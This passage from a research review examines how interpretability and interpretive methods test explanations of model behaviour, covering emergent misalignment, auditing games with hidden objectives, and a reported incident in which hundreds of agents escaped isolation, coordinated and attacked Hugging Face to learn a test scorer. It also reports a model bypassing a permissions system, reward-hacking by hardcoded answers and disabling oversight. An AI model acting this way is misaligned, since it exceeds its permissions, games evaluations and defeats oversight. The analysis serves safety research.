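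For a harder comparison, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector 320 times, each time randomly reversing some of the activation differences that it averages, which is meant to break the link with the behaviour while keeping the other properties of the data. Four rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed the strict threshold set in advance. However, all four pointed in much the same direction as the original, with cosine similarities above 0.8, and a quarter of the 320 had similarities above 0.5. This control therefore partly recreates the vector being tested, so failing it does not show that the vector is unrelated to its label.

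An intervention can also appear to fail because of a coding mistake. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the first version of the steering test relied on every component pointing in the same direction as its matching feature. One pointed the opposite way, so the test steered in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero. The corrected test checks each component's sign before steering.

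Researchers also need to know what else the intervention changed. With a strong penalty, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six fine-tuning subjects. Incoherent replies rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by about 4%. The task was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, and they wanted the model to learn that behavior without becoming more broadly misaligned. A much stronger penalty in the financial advice experiment cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of the replies became incoherent.

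### How a component's effect varies between inputs

An average can mislead about a component as well, because the component may be essential on some inputs and irrelevant on others. *Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a guide to testing model components, uses the conditional average effect to describe this:

τ(w) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = w]

Y(1) is now the outcome when the component runs normally, Y(0) is the outcome when the researcher removes it, and w is a type of input, such as requests for code.

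Suppose a model gives misaligned replies to 60% of prompts that ask for an answer in code and 5% of other prompts. Removing one component lowers the rate on code prompts to 10% and doesn't change the rate on other prompts, so the component's effect is 50 percentage points on code prompts and zero on the rest. If a fifth of the test prompts ask for code, the average effect is only 10 points. Someone who saw only that average could mistake the component for a minor influence on all prompts, when it accounts for most of the misaligned replies to code prompts.

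Emergent misalignment varies with the input in this way. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned replies in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), code templates raised GPT-4o's rate more than a note about Python programming did, and the pattern differed from question to question. These results describe behaviour, so they don't show which components respond to code, but they suggest that a researcher should measure each component's effect separately on code-like prompts.

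Choosing the types of input is difficult because the relevant difference may not be visible in the text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Researchers might therefore group prompts by these activations as well as by topic or format.

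Averaging can also hide the cause of the reply that prompted an investigation. If a component has an attribution of 2 on three of the 35 pairs and zero on the rest, its average is 0.17. It would rank below a component with an attribution of 0.2 on every pair, even though its attribution is ten times as large on those three pairs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over pairs to reduce noise, which is sensible when looking for a common cause. Someone investigating a particular reply should also look at the scores for that prompt and confirm them by removing the component when the model answers it.

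A component's effect depends on the outcome being measured as well as the input. Wang and colleagues found that amplifying the toxic persona component led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a component associated with sarcasm did increase factual errors. The guide's specificity score is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of that effect and the effect on unrelated behaviour. The guide treats scores above 0.8 as a sign of specialisation. If we use the provocative component's steering results as a rough substitute for the results of removing it, and count undesirable endorsement as the unrelated behaviour, its score is 53/(53 + 40), or 0.57.

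### What a successful intervention supports

If removing a component reduces a behaviour and suitable control interventions do not, a researcher can conclude that the component contributes to that behaviour on the inputs tested, but not that it is the only cause. This finding justifies trying a targeted fix for those inputs.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning for longer while penalising the same 20 components, and misalignment gradually returned. It disappeared again when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model as the model generated each new token, so the cause was already present at that layer or earlier. They searched again and found other components in that layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The original 20 had been a major cause, but training could produce the same behaviour through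 other components.

Looking only for components that become more active can also miss part of the cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the components whose activity fell most during fine-tuning on bad advice. Restoring one of them, which is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. But many of the components that best repaired these models caused only limited misalignment when suppressed in the original model. OpenAI suggests that these components protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona and similar components drive it.

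A successful intervention doesn't confirm the name people give a component, since steering would have the same effect under any name. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named one component "provocative" partly because GPT-5 described the steered replies that way, but GPT-5 described the texts that activate the component most as long political arguments. One of the ten components that OpenAI found best at correcting misaligned models is labelled "sad news", which does little to explain why it works.

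A label is more credible if it predicts where the component will be active. Wang and colleagues tested the toxic persona component on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. The component was more active on these than on other kinds of jailbreak in about 93% of pairwise comparisons. This supports the label "persona", though a label can pass one such test and still fail to predict behaviour elsewhere.

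The same bad behaviour can have different causes in different cases. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written answers, and some of the resulting models gave misaligned replies. But the toxic persona component was not very active in these models, and their misalignment correlated closely with incoherence. They think this is probably a different effect from the one they found with synthetic bad advice. Suppressing the toxic persona component would therefore probably do little for these models, even if their misalignment scores were similar to those of models trained on the synthetic advice. Applying the explanation to a different base model would require separate evidence that the same mechanism exists there.

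## How well do mechanistic explanations hold up when they are tested?

Researchers don't know in advance what causes most model behaviours, so they have to test an explanation by checking its predictions. If the explanation is that a misleading name in the prompt caused an error, changing the name should remove the error. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability, meaning that a good explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

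Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the standard to thousands of ordinary behaviours. In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit and misstated the range. Renaming the two parameters "a" and "b", with the rest of the code unchanged, reduced the error to 1 reply in 30, so the original names probably caused most of the errors.

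### How CHIVE turns behaviours into tests

Karvonen and colleagues automated experiments like this one in a pipeline called CHIVE. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and most of the prompts are real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question to detect each one. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and measures how much the behaviour's rate changes. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

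A language model writes these explanations, and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so the team doesn't treat them as correct and uses only the measured outcomes for the evaluation. Each investigation supplies up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between reduces labelling errors from sampling noise. The false claims are not obviously false, because the investigating model selected each edit as promising enough to test.

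The team removed claims with a vague mechanism, an effect that didn't reproduce or an edit that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and one claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
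- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active components at a token, each with an automatically written label.

The predictor was not allowed to steer the model or otherwise change its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. The evaluation therefore tests whether reading activations helps with prediction, but not the combination of attribution and intervention that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used on emergent misalignment.

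### No improvement over reading the transcript

The scores below are AUROCs, which give the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
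| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B, or when Karvonen and colleagues put back the claims they had filtered out. Varying the number of tool calls and token positions didn't help Opus, and neither did an overnight search in which Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings. Members of the team had helped develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

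Opus did not ignore the tools, even though their overall effect was near zero. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were to predicting that the edit would have no effect. The tool made Opus more sceptical of edits in general but no better at telling which ones mattered. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

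The natural-language autoencoder did help the predictor in some cases. In one, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether adding a requirement that the chatbot answer in natural language would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly concluded that it would not. In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default value elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that value removed the behaviour. But the autoencoder described the activations as generating examples of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

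Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the tools' outputs, which usually describe both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never state that one causes the other. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Searching the output for every token, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to a prediction based on the transcript raised its score by only 0.001, which suggests that the transcript already contained nearly all of that information.

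Activations may still contain causal information that better tools might extract, or researchers might also need to analyse the weights and the connections between components.

### How far the negative result reaches

Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, and a complete CHIVE investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model, so predicting an edit's effect has little practical value. The tools matter most when no such experiment is available, and CHIVE is only a proxy for those cases. The behaviours in CHIVE are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. That is possible, but the tools' failure on simple behaviours gives little reason to expect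 them to do better on these.

The best achievable score is unknown too, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and it ended up within 0.03 of the score Opus achieved from the transcript alone. Opus may therefore have already been close to the best achievable score, with little room for the tools to improve it. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has privileged access to the causes of its own behaviour.

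Defenders of these tools often say their main use is to suggest hypotheses that researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without the tool's output, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the defence. However, the study covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and could have unintentionally given hints.

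### Why the tools did better in auditing games

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Activation oracles have also recovered secret words from models trained to hint at a word without saying it.

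One successful strategy for finding such a word is to check which concepts are active just before the model replies and flag any that appear nowhere in the conversation. This works because the fine-tuning has added a concept that doesn't belong there, whereas in CHIVE's cases the cause is a feature of the prompt and doesn't stand out in this way. The task is also different, because a CHIVE predictor already knows the behaviour and has to work out what caused it. An auditor in a game has to identify the hidden behaviour, and a tool that names its subject may be enough for that.

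Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy such models can be to read. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

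δⱼ = (1/n) Σ [h_tuned(xᵢ, j) − h_original(xᵢ, j)]

Here xᵢ is a text, j is the token's position, n is the number of texts and h is the activations at a middle layer. When the researchers translated the average difference for a model trained on false baking facts into words, "culinary" was among the top results. The average should reveal nothing about the subject a model was trained on if fine-tuning changed only how the model handles that subject. Using the differences as steering vectors also made models write text resembling their training data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

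An investigating agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it had this information and could send the models five prompts. Without the information, the best agent did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. The relative difference was larger for specific details, which the agents identified well in 30% of models with the information and 1% without it.

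Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. As expected, three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. Two also became better at predicting ordinary text, but the researchers could not separate the effect from general disruption in the third.

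Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, although it also made one model less likely to treat the false facts as true. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left few traces or none. Developers train commercial assistants on varied data, so a tool that succeeds on a narrowly fine-tuned model would probably work less well on them.

### How the benefit depends on the test model's training

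AuditBench allows a more direct comparison, because it covers several ways of training the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, using documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, either by imitating replies that conceal it or with KTO, which also penalises replies that reveal it. Each behaviour therefore has four versions, which gives 56 models in total.

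An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and finished with ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. The table gives the average change in its success rate from five tools that read or alter activations, compared with ordinary chat access:

| How the behaviour was implanted | Trained by imitation not to reveal it | Trained with KTO not to reveal it |
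|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

The effect averaged over the four groups is close to zero. A researcher who tested only the top-left group would have concluded that the tools work, and one who tested only the right-hand column might have concluded that they do harm. The evidence of harm is weak because the comparison agent had only 224 runs in each group, so its success rate has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. But the gain in the top-left group clearly didn't extend to the other three.

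The five tools also differed in their effects. One steered the model towards honesty, which lowered the success rate across all 56 models from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, so the agent wasted time on false leads. Without this tool, the average gain in the top-left group would have been about 11 points.

The most successful tools didn't use activations. In the best one, a helper model writes many fragments of text for the test model to continue outside the usual chat format, and the agent reads the results. The agent succeeded in 58% of runs with this tool. Prompting could also match the activation tools where they were most useful. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either of two prompting tools. No tool added more than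 2.1 points in the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and then with KTO.

A tool can also find good evidence that the investigator fails to use. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding test answers, a sparse autoencoder revealed components for the formats used in competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the hardcoding. Some of AuditBench's disappointing results may therefore reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This explanation is less likely for CHIVE, where the predictors were more capable and the result held for three of them.

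Some training methods may make the hidden behaviour easier to find simply because they make it stronger. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. To control for differences in strength, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation tools still detected the quirk much more easily after some training methods than others.

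Szablewski and colleagues found that the quirk was often among the hardest to detect when they blended it into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was generally even harder to detect in models that had learned it from another model's replies. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. According to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, also called *The Model Organism Lottery* and based on 54 models, the ranking of training methods was mostly inconsistent across quirks.

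How well a tool works therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. Predicting its performance on a new model requires results from test models trained in many ways.

### When several explanations fit the same behaviour

More than one explanation of a network may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

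A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Or it could compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition holds. When both inputs are 1, both methods output 0, but the two intermediate values are 1 in the first method and 0 in the second. A mechanistic explanation should establish which method the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

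Méloux and colleagues first isolated every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and ran each one alone. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logical operations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and searching for neurons that could be carrying them out. To test each match, they changed the neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Because the tests supported both methods, they could not identify the real one.

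As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one such explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

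These counts make the explanations seem more different than they are, because the XOR network has only 18 connections and its 85 circuits must overlap heavily. Language models are also vastly larger and learn far more varied tasks, and nobody can list all their circuits, so the study doesn't show that they have the same problem. It does show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, and any claim that the problem disappears at scale still needs evidence.

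An engineer who can use a circuit to predict and control a behaviour may not care that another circuit would serve equally well. It is riskier to claim that disabling the circuit will remove the behaviour, because a circuit can be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu encountered this problem when misalignment returned through components they had not penalised.

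Weak criteria are also a problem for the labels on a sparse autoencoder's components. Researchers often use automated scores to judge how interpretable the components are. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found similar scores for trained networks and for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a component plays a part in what the model has learned, unless the researcher also reports the score for a random network.

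### Reporting a mechanistic finding

Anthropic uses activation-reading tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. One recent card included a claim that a model had viewed its bypass of a permissions system as a legitimate strategy. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim about the model's state is reassuring only if a counterfactual is also true, namely that the model would not have bypassed the system if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate.

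Most such case studies don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. The conclusion may already have been visible in the model's written reasoning. A better study would give one investigator the transcript and another the transcript with the tool's output, on the same cases, and compare how accurate their predictions are.

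Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. In the permissions example, researchers could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the bypass is forbidden, then rerun the task. If the model bypassed the system just as often, a belief that the bypass was legitimate would probably not be the main cause. If it stopped, that would support the explanation, although the added sentence might also have made the model more cautious in general. To help separate these effects, researchers could also test a sentence of similar length that forbids something irrelevant.

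Some causes, such as unspoken evaluation awareness, are much harder to isolate. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on cases researchers can check.

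## What do interpretive approaches add?

Before researchers can test why a model bypassed a permissions system, they have to decide what kind of act the bypass was. The model may have knowingly broken a rule, misunderstood the rule, or treated an error message as another obstacle to get around. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by counting bypasses, and each calls for a different remedy.

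Researchers use "interpretive" for at least three approaches. Some code transcripts by a set procedure, some argue that an output has no meaning apart from its context, and some criticise the fixed concepts that mechanistic work relies on. Coding transcripts is the most developed as a method, because others can repeat it and compare results.

### Coding transcripts

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a technique makes a model hide its mistakes. A researcher draws a random sample of transcripts from runs with and without the technique, then writes a codebook that defines each category and explains how to treat borderline cases. The codebook might count a transcript as "hiding a mistake" only if the model noticed the mistake and then reported success, and put transcripts where the model never noticed it in another category.

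At least two coders then label the transcripts separately, without knowing which runs used the technique. Someone also looks for contrary cases, such as a model admitting a mistake that nobody would have found. If the codebook needs changes, the researcher revises it using practice transcripts, then codes new transcripts for the results.

Coders can agree often by luck when a behaviour is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

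κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of transcripts on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Suppose two coders each flag 10 of 100 transcripts, five of which both flag. They agree on 90 of the 100 transcripts but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so κ is 0.44.

A high kappa shows that coders can apply the codebook consistently, but the readings they agree on may still be wrong. This is a particular risk when the coders are two copies of one language model, which may misread the same passages in the same way.

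### Inferring a motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Three outside investigators spent six days studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

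The agents' circumstances are part of the case for this motive. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A stolen answer therefore seemed of little use to them, and they had much more to gain from learning about the scorer.

The investigators also had AI analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reasons each one gave. An agent could have several tags:

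| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the tag counts, including the 97, do little to separate the two motives. The conclusion depends more on a further judgement about each agent's primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to distinguish, since an agent might want another agent's transcript for clues about the scorer. The investigators also had no time to inspect the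 tags carefully. Having people code some of the same transcripts would show how far to trust the 60% figure.

The investigators also considered whether the agents had mistaken the attack for part of the test. Scans of 10 to 30 transcripts found no agent that had concluded this, and several agents had written that the attack was outside their task. Even if 30 transcripts were chosen at random, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations, but this question was outside the investigation's scope.

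A reader's comment on a post by one of the investigators, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating with others or influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This fits the interest in the scorer. It fits less well with agents risking failure on their own tasks to get information for the others, although some of them believed they could no longer pass.

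There were exceptions. One agent decided not to take part, and others limited what they did on ethical grounds, but such concerns rarely changed behaviour much. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, mainly because the analysis agents were unreliable. They overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive, and a second agent reviewing the same act reported that the first had overstated the concern. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

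Results also depended heavily on definitions. Under a narrow definition, about 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Either figure is therefore best quoted with its definition.

### Meaning that depends on context

Coders using a codebook need to agree on what a reply means, which is harder when they come from different cultures. A Japanese speaker may understand "that would be a little difficult" as a clear refusal, while a coder reading a literal English translation may not.

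*Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert et al., 2026) argues that such problems are unavoidable when a model produces cultural material such as conversation, stories or images. Hermeneutics is the study of how people interpret things and what makes an interpretation legitimate. A central idea is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses each line of a poem to revise their view of the whole, then rereads the line in light of that view. The paper describes three difficulties: meaning arises only in a particular context, several interpretations may be valid at once, and valid interpretations may conflict.

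They draw three principles for evaluation from this:

- Evaluations should be iterative. A model's reply may look harmless alone but form part of a long attempt to make a lonely user dependent on it. Kommers and colleagues cite research in which models' relationship-building behaviour appeared only after several turns.
- Evaluations should include people, because some harms, such as overreliance, occur only when somebody uses the system.
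- Evaluations should measure the cultural context as well as the output, for instance by recording which groups find a reply appropriate.

An evaluator can apply the last principle quantitatively. Suppose a technique makes a model decline dangerous requests more indirectly, and one group of raters labels 90 of 100 such replies as refusals while another labels only 40. Reporting the average of 65 would hide that users in the second group may not realise the model has refused. The evaluator should report both figures and find out which group resembles the model's users.

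Kommers and colleagues illustrate their argument with other people's benchmarks and run no experiments. Their case is strongest for art and conversation. It is weaker for safety questions that have one right answer whatever the reader's culture, such as whether the instructions in a reply would produce a working poison. They also don't explain how an evaluator should choose between conflicting interpretations when a developer needs a decision.

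*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) includes a close reading of a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. Roose coaxed the chatbot into describing destructive urges. It then accused him of manipulating it, and later declared its love for him. Jones and colleagues, drawing partly on linguistic anthropology, tried to analyse only the language, whereas many commentators wondered what was going on inside Sydney.

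One interpretive reading of Roose's conversation with Sydney uses politeness theory, which holds that a question calls for an answer and that someone who refuses is expected to soften the refusal with an apology or a reason. When Roose asked for its code name, Sydney apologised and explained that the name was confidential. Roose often ignored Sydney's questions about him, and he repeatedly professed friendship to get past its refusals. On this reading, Sydney's accusation followed a series of breaches of politeness that a human speaker might also have objected to.

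Unlike speculation about Sydney's feelings, this reading suggests an experiment. A researcher could rerun similar conversations with a current model, answer its questions in half the conversations and ignore them in the rest, and compare how often the model makes accusations. Until someone does this, the breaches are only a possible cause. The transcript is also a poor guide to how chatbots usually respond to rudeness, because it became famous for being strange. Jones and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they infer from such fluent conversation that models have fairly robust internal representations of culture, because testing that would require looking inside a model.

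### Concepts that may not stay fixed

If the meaning of behaviour shifts with context, the concepts researchers use to explain it may have to shift too. The MoSSAIC posts, written by AI safety researchers, raise this concern. They claim that researchers doing mechanistic work are betting that models contain stable structures and that these structures will stay relevant to the behaviour people care about. For example, a researcher who finds a component for deception in a current model is betting that future models will have something similar and that deception will still depend on it.

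The fine-tuning results described earlier are mixed. After Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the first 20 components, misalignment came back through others, but OpenAI's "provocative" component could drive two different kinds of bad behaviour. These results cover only a few models and behaviours, so they don't settle whether the bet is good in general.

The proposed alternative, Live Theory, would have AI systems help researchers build and revise formal concepts for each context as needed, instead of relying on one definition for all contexts. It is still a research programme, and its supporters have yet to show that it works. They could test it by giving one team a fixed definition of deception and another team a definition adapted to each setting, then comparing how well each team predicts behaviour in new cases.

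Adaptable concepts would also make techniques harder to compare. If the definition of deception changes between two models, a lower rate in the second model may come from the new definition rather than the technique.

### A clinical reading of safety instructions

Interpretation can also start from experience in another field. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, draws on two decades of clinical work with sex offenders. Some offenders learn to explain precisely why their actions were harmful. This satisfies the treatment programme but leaves the conditions for reoffending unchanged. Fukui calls this insight-action dissociation and argues that safety measures produce something similar in groups of language models, which learn to say the right things without acting on them. "Iatrogenesis" means harm caused by treatment, and Fukui considers this harm an inherent part of alignment rather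 than an occasional side effect.

Fukui draws on Michel Foucault's account of pastoral power, in which people experience control as care and come to regard its rules as their own character. Fukui argues that a model trained in this way can't object to its constraints without breaking them, so the training also suppresses complaints about it.

The main evidence comes from simulations in which four copies of Llama 3.3 70B live together in a closed facility. At each turn, an agent speaks publicly, whispers to another agent or writes a private monologue. Some agents had no system prompt, some had Meta's standard safety prompt, and some had that prompt plus six ethical principles and an instruction to check every output against them. In five early sets of runs with the longest prompt, a coder judged that 67% of monologues expressed conflict just after a compliant public statement, compared with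 none in an English condition with no system prompt.

One person did this coding. An independent check on 40 pairs of statements gave a kappa of 1.00, but Fukui notes that most of the pairs from low-constraint conditions contained no conflict, which made them easy to agree on. If only four of the 40 had contained conflict, missing one would have lowered kappa to 0.84, and missing two to 0.64.

The longest prompt tells agents to examine their own outputs, so monologues full of self-examination may just show that the agents followed this instruction. Fukui acknowledges other harmless explanations, such as a model sorting different kinds of content into its public and private channels.

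For a theory like this, it matters what observation would count against it. Fukui names three:

- More complex constraints have no relationship to the dissociation index.
- Different models avoid forbidden topics in the same way.
- Tests of individual agents predict how a group will behave.

Fukui reports that none of these occurred. However, Fukui acknowledges basing the dissociation index on a pattern already in the data, so those data could hardly have contradicted it. The last condition requires testing agents individually, but every simulation put four agents together.

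A deeper problem comes from combining this index with the collective pathology index from Fukui's other experiments. Adding their formulas gives

collective pathology + dissociation = 2 × z(private thought)

If the amount of private thought stays the same, any fall in one index produces an equal rise in the other. Both scores can be below average only if agents write less private thought than average. Under a theory that defines a rise in either index as a disorder, almost any change will therefore count as one.

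One prediction ran some risk of being wrong. Fukui expected that strongly constrained agents would behave the same whether or not someone secretly censored one member of the group, and reports that the effect of censorship "vanished entirely". In Japanese, censorship had no clear effect even without a system prompt, when it changed the average dissociation score by −0.39. With the longest prompt, the change was +0.49. In English, the change fell from 2.18 to 0.29, which fits the prediction better, but with ten runs per condition, the 95% interval around 0.29 runs from about −0.9 to 1.5.

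In a fairer test, the measures would be fixed in advance, and blind coders would judge whether the agents actually protected the person under pressure. The test would also include a control prompt of similar length that tells agents to check their outputs for something unrelated to ethics, such as spelling. If the safety prompt increased protection and produced no more private conflict than the control, that would count against the theory. If both prompts produced the same amount of private conflict, the self-checking would probably be the cause.

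### Anecdotes and mental vocabulary

Both the incident report and the clinical reading describe models in terms of motives, distress and insight. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns that this kind of evidence has misled scientists before. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

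The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often similar combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. In his longest sequence, Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange, with no grammar.

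Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid mental vocabulary that the evidence doesn't justify. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then described it as scheming when it disabled an oversight mechanism. The model may only have been following the instruction.

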